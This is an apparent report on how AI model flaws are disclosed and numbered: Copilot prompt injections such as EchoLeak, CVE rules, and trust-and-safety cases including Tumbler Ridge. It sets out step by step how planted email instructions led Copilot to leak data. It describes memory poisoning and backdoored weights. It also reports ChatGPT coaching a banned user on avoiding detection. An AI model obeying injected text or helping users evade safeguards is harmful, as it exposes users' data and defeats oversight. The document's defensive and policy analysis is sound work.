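A year before Russell's dispute, the security startup Aim Security had reported a prompt injection that Microsoft did accept. EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked:

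1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The attacker had repeated the instructions under many workplace topics to make this more likely.
3. Copilot followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could see, and put it in the web address of an image.
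4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker through one of Microsoft's own services.

The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. Willison points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack needed a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

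Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, in line with its classification. *Compositional Threat Analysis* records that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect an attack that works over a network and needs neither an account nor a click. The formula gives 7.5 if such an attack only exposes data, and 9.3 if the assessor also decides that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that the attacker can alter a little data. Two competent assessors can therefore put the same leak in different severity bands.

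Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the Copilot flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, called this very long for such a flaw. He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Even a critical rating doesn't help much if the staff who can fix the flaw don't yet understand it. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted".

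### Varonis's one-click chains

Varonis, another security company, reported a chain of three Copilot flaws in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the victim only had to click a link to Copilot's real website, and the page then ran the attacker's prompt as if the victim had typed it. If the victim had connected a Gmail account, Copilot could read the emails, including any passwords in them, and send them to the attacker. A web page could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Varonis used this to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless.

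Microsoft fixed the chain on its servers in August 2026. The chain received the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a high severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

SearchLeak, a similar chain from Varonis, also needed one click and could take a victim's emails, security codes and files, but it got a much lower score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because of the click, and attributes the label "critical" to Varonis. The Cloud Security Alliance says the critical rating came from Microsoft. Under Microsoft's AI classification, a one-click theft of data should be rated "important". The same flaw could therefore reasonably be labelled medium, important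 or critical, so people who compare ratings need to know which scale each one comes from.

### What moved a flaw across the line

| Finding | Who wrote the instructions or code? | Who else did the finder show to be at risk? | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's system prompt leaks | Finder | Nobody | Closed |
| Russell's file upload | Finder | Nobody | Closed |
| Russell's sandbox commands | Finder | Nobody | Closed |
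| EchoLeak | Outsider, by email | Employee who used Copilot | Critical, 9.3 |
| CoSnitch | Outsider, by link or web page | Person who clicked or asked for a summary | High, 8.8 |

Reports were accepted when there was evidence that an outsider could take another person's data or act through their account. The technique didn't decide the outcome, because prompt injection appears in both accepted and rejected reports. Neither did the lack of a complete fix, since Microsoft accepted EchoLeak even though Gruss thinks that removing the underlying weakness will require redesigning AI agents.

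This is a sensible test for deciding what to fix first, and Mynavi News adds that even Microsoft doesn't have enough developers to deal with every weakness researchers point out. But Lahav's escape began with a way to make Copilot run code it was supposed to refuse, which on its own would have looked much like one of Russell's findings. A company that uses the test to close such reports and then forgets them may not recognise the first step of a later attack.

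### A procedure for disputes

Microsoft's bounty terms let it reject a submission at its "sole discretion". Researchers can still argue, and sometimes it works. Microsoft (2026) profiles a researcher named Harun, who says that clear reasoning and respectful collaboration often lead to a good outcome even when staff are sceptical at first. But a system that depends on persistence favours people with time and confidence. A company could use a short procedure instead:

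1. **State the boundary.** The finder writes one sentence about what should have been impossible, such as "an email from a stranger should not be able to make Copilot send out my files". The company replies with what it thinks the boundary is.
2. **Show the affected party.** The finder demonstrates the harm using two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. If the victim is outside the product, as with a weapons jailbreak, the finder explains who could be hurt and how.
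3. **Record the rejection.** The company writes down who rejected the report, which criterion it failed, which version of the product they tested and how many times they tried.
4. **Allow one appeal outside the team that rejected it.** The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to reopen the report and assign it to an owner.

In Russell's case, stating the boundary would probably have settled the sandbox finding quickly, because he could have agreed that he hadn't broken out. Microsoft would also have had to explain what the file restriction protects. Giving a separate reason for each finding would have let him challenge the weakest one without reopening all four.

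The appeal should go to someone who understands the kind of harm in dispute. If the security team rejects a jailbreak because no data leaked, a trust-and-safety lead can judge whether the answer was dangerous. If the two sides disagree only about a score, they should compare their answers to each CVSS question. For EchoLeak, this comparison would have shown whether the disagreement was about how far the damage spread or about whether the attacker could change anything.

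Appeals take time, and staff may have little to spare if they receive many unreliable reports. The company can require an appeal to identify a factual mistake or add new evidence, and can refuse a second appeal. It should still reopen a closed report, without waiting for an appeal, if the product changes. For example, a sandbox with no network connection may safely contain a stranger's commands, but the company should review the report again if the sandbox gains internet access.

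## Deciding whether a model flaw gets a vulnerability identifier

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity rating and a public identifier, CVE-2025-32711. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities under these identifiers. A CVE ID lets people be sure they are talking about the same flaw, but it doesn't require anyone to fix it.

### What the identifier does

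Suppose a hospital's IT staff read about a flaw in the news, get an email about it from a supplier and see an alert from a scanning tool. If all three give the same CVE ID, the staff know they have one problem, not three. They can then look up the CVE record, which must name the type of flaw and at least one affected product, and should list the fixed versions. They still have to decide how urgent the flaw is. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a record shows that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

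More than 530 organisations can assign CVE IDs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include software companies, bug bounty platforms and research firms. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, became one in December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023). Each CNA assigns IDs within a set scope, such as its own products.

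The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an ID. That CNA is often the company that makes the product, so the company often decides first whether a flaw in its own product counts as a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the company declines, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a "Root", an organisation that supervises other CNAs. If the flaw is still private and the company thinks it isn't a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. In one case discussed by the CVE Board, which governs the programme, a vendor and a second CNA disagreed about a researcher's report, and the second CNA eventually published the record.

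The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of mistakes, such as SQL injection. Each product that contains an SQL injection flaw can get its own CVE ID. Cisco explains that developers should ideally deal with CWE weaknesses while designing or building a product. CVE IDs are mainly for people who already have the product.

Prompt injection also has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. By November 2026, 29 CVE records cited it. Under its guidance, a different entry might be needed if the core problem is jailbreaking, or if the product relied on third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. The guidance doesn't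 name the entry to use for jailbreaks. A CWE entry can't determine whether a particular jailbreak deserves a CVE ID, because it describes a type of mistake and not a flaw in a product.

### Four flaws under the current rules

The CVE rules in force since 25 August 2026 define a vulnerability much as security teams do, by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) finds a vulnerability, it must check that the product is or was publicly available, that the flaw is or will be public, and that the flaw falls within its scope. It must also decide how many IDs to assign. It can't refuse an ID solely because the product uses AI.

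A flaw in a library that loads models is the easiest case. Some model file formats can contain code as well as weights, and an unsafe library runs that code when it opens the file. An attacker who gets someone to load such a file can take over that person's computer, which breaks all three guarantees. The library's maintainers get the first chance to assign an ID. Every product that includes the faulty code shares that ID, so a company that uses the library can search for one number. If the library can be used safely but applications use it unsafely, each vulnerable application gets its own ID.

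Prompt injection in a coding tool can be almost as straightforward. DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source coding agent by the developer esengine, had a flaw that let planted instructions reach the model, and a public write-up describes using it to run commands. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published a record of the flaw in November 2026. The flaw affects versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 but not 2.53.0, so users can check their version and upgrade, even though nobody has solved prompt injection in general. Alongside CWE-1427, the record cites a second CWE entry, which covers products that accept untrusted data mixed with trusted data.

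Coding tools also produce disputes about what their makers intended. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code that lets an attacker hide commands in a file path. The database marks the record as disputed. A CNA rejected a related ID, CVE-2026-35022. According to the copy of that record at Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability data, the behaviour was intended because the tool's help text warned people to use its non-interactive mode only in trusted directories. If a warning were always enough to rule out an ID, a vendor could avoid one for almost any prompt injection by telling users to open only files they trust.

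Jailbreaks of hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, are the hardest case. If a model's refusal to help build weapons counts as a security policy, a jailbreak violates that policy and meets the definition of a vulnerability. But under the rules, CNAs should not treat the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. Classifiers that look for forbidden content are imperfect in this way, and refusal training arguably is too, so most jailbreaks would probably not qualify.

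There is an exception for a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented the technique. Suppose a company's filter checks typed messages, but an engineer forgot to connect it to uploaded files. A jailbreak by upload would exploit an ordinary programming mistake and could get an ID, while a role-play that gets the model to answer probably couldn't. When a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide, the rules recommend assigning an ID so that people can discuss the problem. A CNA could cite that recommendation to justify giving an ID to a serious universal jailbreak, though the rules give more support to withholding one.

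Finally, suppose an attacker alters the weights of a published model so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Under the rules, a CNA may treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability. It should usually do so here, because everyone who downloaded the file needs to delete it, and the rules recommend an ID when people other than the supplier have to act. The record would need to identify the exact file, since the clean one may have the same name. A model built as malware from the start probably wouldn't qualify, because the rules exclude general-purpose malicious code.

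### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an ID should almost always go to the software around a model. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, would have people ask two questions before they assign an ID to a model:

1. Has the model failed at inference, the computation that turns an input into an answer, in a way that violates a security property?
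2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it, or does it only restate that a known kind of attack works on all models?

NVIDIA says the answer to both is nearly always no, and goes through the main attacks to explain why. If someone copies a model by sending it a huge number of queries, the service should have limited the queries or given less detailed answers. If someone extracts training data, the surrounding system should have monitored for that. A jailbreak succeeds because the application doesn't detect or contain the hostile prompt. If a file runs malicious code when it is loaded, the fault is in the file format or in the framework that loads and runs the model.

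NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the vulnerability lies in the application that passes on the attacker's commands. NVIDIA allows one exception, when someone deliberately poisons training data and this leaves a reproducible backdoor in a particular weight file. People can track that file as a distinct object, although NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better response.

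Some of the history supports NVIDIA's position. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses an early CVE ID for a machine-learning flaw, in an email security product from Proofpoint. Attackers could build a copy of the product's model from the scores it gave emails. The remedy was to reveal less information, which didn't require changing the model.

But some fixes do change the model. NVIDIA mentions differential privacy as a system-level protection for training data, yet developers commonly apply it by adding noise during training, so the protection ends up in the weights. Refusal training changes the weights too. NVIDIA also describes CVE IDs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas the CVE rules recommend assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists.

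The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it looks, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Under the CVE rules, if products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality, and there is no secure way to use it, the CNA must assign a single ID for all of them. Prompt injection arguably fits this description, in which case the ID would belong to the model. NVIDIA's best answer is that many products can use the model securely, since developers can remove the tools that make an injection harmful. That is a good reason to give the applications separate IDs.

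The answer to NVIDIA's second question is different for models that people download. Suppose a developer botches the refusal training for version 3 of an open model, so a simple trick defeats it, but the same trick fails on version 2. The problem is specific to version 3, and a company using it could go back to version 2 or add a filter. An ID would help that company, but it would help users of a hosted chatbot much less because they can't choose to go back to an earlier version.

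The CVE catalogue contains few attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.57% of them as relevant to AI. Conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, the software used to build AI systems, made up 1.05% of all records (roughly 1,340), and attacks on the AI itself made up 0.52% (roughly 670). Records of attacks on the AI itself began to increase in 2024.

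These figures fit NVIDIA's view but don't test it, because CNAs that agree with NVIDIA would keep flaws in models out of the catalogue. The smaller figure is also sensitive to labelling errors. If the agents wrongly labelled 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records as attacks on AI, about 630 entries would be false, nearly the whole category.

### The CVE programme's own attempt

The CVE programme set up an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By December it had 30 members and had written a survey to find out which AI flaws people considered "CVE-able". At that month's CVE Board meeting, one member worried that, without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide the question instead (CVE Board, 2024).

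On 8 January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the group was drafting a document to clarify the programme's position. Two weeks later, the group reported the survey's results. It had asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The Board's notes describe the results as "surprisingly mixed", but they give no figures, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft, so the phrase may not be anyone's considered judgement. Even so, people who had volunteered to work on the problem disagreed about basic cases. The group was also trying to settle what to call a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about terminology.

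By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft focused on model-loading flaws and prompt injection. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. CVE Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 rules don't list a playbook among the documents CNAs may need to consult, so a CNA with a difficult AI report must rely mainly on rules written for all technologies.

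### What OpenAI and Anthropic will number

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities", and asks people to report them through other channels. Because this exclusion is in writing, someone who has already published a jailbreak can take it to a Root without waiting 72 hours for OpenAI to answer.

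OpenAI also generally reserves IDs only for flaws in software it distributes, not for those on its own servers. A prompt injection that made ChatGPT leak a user's emails could earn its finder a reward and get fixed without getting a public ID. This makes sense if the purpose of an ID is to tell people what to install, since users of a hosted service have nothing to install. But a company whose employees used ChatGPT while the flaw existed may need to find out what leaked.

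Other companies do assign IDs to such flaws. According to the CVE Board's December 2024 notes, Microsoft started an initiative in June 2024 to publish IDs for cloud vulnerabilities that need no customer action, and Google followed. The ID Microsoft gave CoSnitch, which it had fixed on its own servers, is consistent with that initiative. The CVE Program's rules recommend an ID if a flaw could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. They also bar CNAs from deciding solely on the type of technology, and name cloud services as an example. A blanket exclusion of server-side flaws would be hard to reconcile with these rules, but OpenAI's "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

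*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. Including services differs from OpenAI's usual practice, but a scope only sets out which flaws a CNA may number, not which it will. Anthropic now gets the first chance to decide on reports like the two about Claude Code.

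This role is different from the one in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The six-month pilot is for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. Participants cannot assign an ID to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, they can assign one after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. The pilot doesn't affect whether a flaw in the AI company's own model gets an ID.

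Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID can depend on which CNA handles the report. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned an ID to a flaw in OpsTree's REMS, whose chat assistant reveals its system prompt when a logged-in user asks in the right way. Microsoft closed Russell's reports of the same behavior in Copilot. Comparing the two products by their number of CVE records would therefore be misleading.

CERT/CC applied a broader definition when it published its two notes on jailbreaks in 2025. Its notes don't depend on the CVE programme. For example, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past a detector made by Cylance, and CERT/CC published a note about it in 2019. The flaw never received a CVE ID, as Cattell and colleagues point out. The jailbreak notes provided a public reference, dates, and a list of companies with their responses. Such notes are a good option for a flaw that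 affects many companies, but CERT/CC couldn't write one for every jailbreak.

### What is lost without a name

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't easily check whether a flaw with no standard name affects it, because one source may call the flaw "the role-play trick" and another "the fictional-scene bypass". Zafran, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, argues that inconsistent descriptions make it harder to write detection rules and set deadlines for fixes. Zafran would benefit from more IDs, but the complaint is plausible. CERT/CC's second note would have been far less useful if each affected company had described the jailbreak in its own words.

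Names also help people recognise duplicates. Before assigning IDs, a CNA has to consider whether two flaws are independently fixable, meaning that a company could fix one without fixing the other. If the CNA isn't sure, it should use one ID. For jailbreaks, people may not know this until after the fix. One round of training may stop two prompts that look unrelated, yet one of two prompts that differ by a word may keep working. Assigning CVE IDs would make someone record whether two flaws count as the same, which others could then check, though it wouldn't remove Google's difficulty with duplicates.

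Perhaps the biggest loss is that outsiders can't verify a repair. A CVE record can list a fixed version, and anyone with copies of the flawed and fixed versions can test whether the flaw is gone. Users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they have, and they can't reproduce the flaw once the developer has changed the model. So they can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem, blocked the one prompt in the report, or changed something else that happened to stop it. The flaw may also return in the next model, and without an identifier for the original, outsiders may not notice the repeat.

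Giving every jailbreak an ID would have drawbacks too. The CVE programme published 48,171 IDs in 2025, and one engineer forecasts 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Adding jailbreaks that provide nothing beyond what a web search does would make useful records harder to find. IDs also have to become public, which is awkward for a jailbreak that still works, although a record can describe a flaw without including the prompt. Because participants in the private biology bounties have to keep their findings secret, the most dangerous jailbreaks are among the least likely to get a public ID.

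### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and the AI Vulnerability Database

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system for flaws that don't fit the CVE definition. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer first has to state that intent and scope in an extended model card. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files.

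Someone who thinks a model violates its model card (the finder) submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The developer checks whether the inputs produce those outputs, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. The developer can reject the report, including on statistical grounds, or ask for more data. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer that the finder may not see. If the panel agrees with the finder, the flaw gets official recognition, much as a vulnerability does from a CVE ID.

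The statistical requirement exists because machine-learning models are expected to make mistakes, so one spam email in an inbox doesn't show that a spam filter is faulty. If a researcher tests the malware detector on 200 malicious files chosen at random, and it misses 35, the report is strong evidence that the detector's miss rate is higher than the promised 10%. At that rate, it should miss about 20, and 35 or more misses would happen in fewer than one test in 1,000. If the researcher had instead picked files already known to evade the detector, the same 35 misses would show nothing about its overall miss rate.

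This requirement works well for bias and ordinary error, where the harm builds up over many answers. It is less suitable for jailbreaks, since even one set of instructions for a nerve agent may be unacceptable. Cattell and colleagues accept that some incidents are intolerable even once, and that a report can consist of a single sample. They also consider a repeatable method for evading a spam filter much more valuable than a collection of emails the filter missed. A jailbreak report would similarly need to show the method and how reliably it works, but not the model's average behaviour.

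A more serious weakness is that developers write their own cards. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable scope statement is that a model has no protections, so prompt injections are out of scope. A developer could exclude its most embarrassing flaws in the same way. The paper's partial remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the card excludes it. Somebody would also have to choose and pay the panel, and developers would have to accept its rulings. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that taking the final decision away from the developer departs significantly from how CNAs work.

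The existing AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes a less demanding approach. According to Zafran, it classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise, and it assesses open-source models. It can therefore publish a description of a flaw that no CNA would accept. But an AVID entry doesn't make anyone responsible for the flaw, and when Cattell and colleagues reviewed the database in 2024, it had no process for coordinated disclosure and no way for a developer to reply to an entry.

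A company can adopt the best part of the flaw disclosure proposal without waiting for a panel. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the data behind each accepted report and rerunning the test periodically, because a fix in one version may not carry over to the next. The company could give every accepted jailbreak a permanent number, repeat the test on each new model, and publish the number, the date of the fix and the latest result without revealing how the jailbreak works. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's tests. The company would also have to vary the wording of each attack, since a model trained to refuse the original prompt may still answer a paraphrase.

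## Handling harmful outputs and abusive users

OpenAI doesn't assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, and most bug bounties don't pay for them. Reports of these failures usually go to the trust-and-safety team, which has to deal with both the answer the company's product gave and the user, who may have wanted to use it to hurt someone.

### Three kinds of content failure

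A complaint about a chatbot's answer may mean that the model broke a rule, that the rule was bad, or that someone misused an acceptable answer.

When a model gives an answer that the rules forbid, such as instructions for building a bomb, the model or its filters need fixing, not the rules. Trust-and-safety staff can tighten a filter, but they need the alignment team to retrain the model.

If the rules allow an answer that they shouldn't, a reviewer who follows them will close the complaint. The model may be doing exactly what its trainers wanted. Only someone with the authority to change the rules can fix the problem. In a large company, that may require lawyers and policy executives as well as the trust-and-safety team.

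People can also abuse output that a model is allowed to produce. A love letter is harmless until a romance scammer sends it to a victim. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers and influence operations, some of which posed as a dating agency or a law firm. Training a model to refuse love letters would mostly frustrate legitimate users, so the investigators who can find and ban the scammers should be responsible for this kind of failure.

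### From a flag to a repair

The table follows a harmful answer from the first flag to the last repair. Many cases need only some of these steps.

| Step | Who can act | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a user report or a filter hit | Trust and safety | Engineers who keep the filters and logs running |
| Check the answer against the written policy | Trust-and-safety reviewers | The policy's authors, and specialists such as doctors |
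| Restrict or ban the account | Trust and safety | Security, to recognise a banned user who comes back |
| Change the filter | Trust and safety | Product engineers, who have to release the change |
| Retrain the model | Alignment | Trust and safety, for examples and a clear standard |
| Change the policy | The policy's owner | Legal staff and executives who must approve it |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains the first three steps. Automated tools scan conversations for possible violations, using methods such as hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange in context, including how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to investigators who assess the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban.

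The post has much less on what happens to the model afterwards. OpenAI says only that it keeps strengthening its models in response to what it observes. Reviewers can easily overlook the model's failure at this point, because the case looks finished once the user is banned, but the model may give the next person the same answer. A reviewer who bans someone should open a separate ticket for the answer, with its own owner, before closing the one about the user.

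A filter can take effect quickly, but one that blocks every mention of suicide will also cut off people who are asking for help. Retraining takes more work but can be more discriminating. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should treat people in distress, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the retrained model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Banning users could not have achieved this reduction, but the trust-and-safety team still needed its filters and reviewers for the poor responses that remained.

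### Meta's rules allowed the wrong thing

In August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to give false medical information.

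Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Approval by several departments can make each of them less careful. Lawyers may look mainly for legal trouble and engineers for rules they can't implement, and both may assume that somebody else has thought about children. The standards would have been harder to approve if one person or team had been responsible for asking about child safety.

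Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Because Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, a reviewer could have treated the same conversation as a violation under one and acceptable under the other. A company with overlapping rules needs to decide in advance which takes precedence.

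Meta removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, but Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Deleting a rule doesn't retrain a model, so if trainers used the old wording to judge a chatbot's answers, the chatbot may keep following it until the alignment team corrects its behavior.

In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US Senator Hawley demanded to know who had approved Meta's chatbot standards and how long they had been in effect. He also asked for every draft and for the instructions staff used to enforce the standards. Senator Markey criticised Meta for revising them only after Reuters had made them public. A company that records who approved each rule, and when, can answer questions like Hawley's quickly. A reviewer worried about a rule could also use the record to find the right person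 to contact before a journalist does.

### Grok and the option of switching a feature off

Around January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images. A trust-and-safety team can delete such an image and ban whoever requested it. But a real person in the picture may never have used the product, and deletion helps only partly if others have already copied the image. An image generator can also produce pictures much faster than reviewers can judge them.

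In a case like this, the most useful early decision is whether to switch the feature off, or block edits to photographs of real people, until the company's filters improve. Limiting the feature to paying customers would make offenders easier to trace, but the model could still make the same images. A product executive normally makes the decision and may be reluctant to withdraw something popular. The trust-and-safety team therefore needs authority to suspend a feature for perhaps a day or two while the executive decides.

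### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company didn't tell the police until after the shooting.

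Accounts differ on who made that decision. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian authorities, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Fortune (2026) relays the same reporting but attributes the decision to the employees. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the government of British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused.

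In September, thirty people who were at the school made a more specific allegation, that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators and that the CEO, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, was involved. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and he said they work to define the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases. His statement doesn't identify who made the final decision in this case. No court has ruled on the allegations.

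OpenAI says it didn't refer the account because it didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In late February, the company told Canadian ministers that it had since made this standard more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Under the new standard, it would have referred the account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI had made the change "several months ago" but wouldn't give the date.

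If the change came before the shooting, as that phrase suggests, OpenAI had adopted a standard that the banned account met but had not applied it to the old case in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company in March to recheck everything it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Whenever companies lower a threshold for reporting danger, they should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

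The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, reviewed much of her chat history. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he found that ChatGPT explained why her first account had attracted attention and advised her on how to avoid this in future. In September, Follman was still waiting for OpenAI to tell him whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

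The reviewers who banned the first account could not have fixed either problem on their own. Security teams build the kind of detection needed to recognise a returning user, and the alignment team would have to train ChatGPT not to coach people in evading its safeguards. OpenAI has since said it improved its detection of repeat violators.

OpenAI also seems to have lacked a ready contact in the Canadian police. British Columbia's government says the company attended an already scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting but did not mention its concerns about the shooter's chats. OpenAI asked for RCMP contact details a day later, according to the website Seek Your Sounds. It then promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon had still not seen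 a detailed plan for keeping this and other promises. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

A US federal court is considering whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that they had no duty to warn and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was killed in the attack, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting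 lawsuits*). If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, the decision to refer a case like this to the police would remain largely a matter of company policy unless legislators act, which makes it more important to know who inside the company decides.

### How readily should a company call the police?

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would catch more dangerous people but also send officers to more innocent ones. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warns in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any such reporting system will have false positives. He mentions parents who got into trouble through automated reporting after photographing their child in the bath.

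Rare events make this problem worse. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones. Human reviewers then have to find the 90. Even if they wrongly report just 1% of the harmless users who were flagged, the police will receive about 1,000 false reports.

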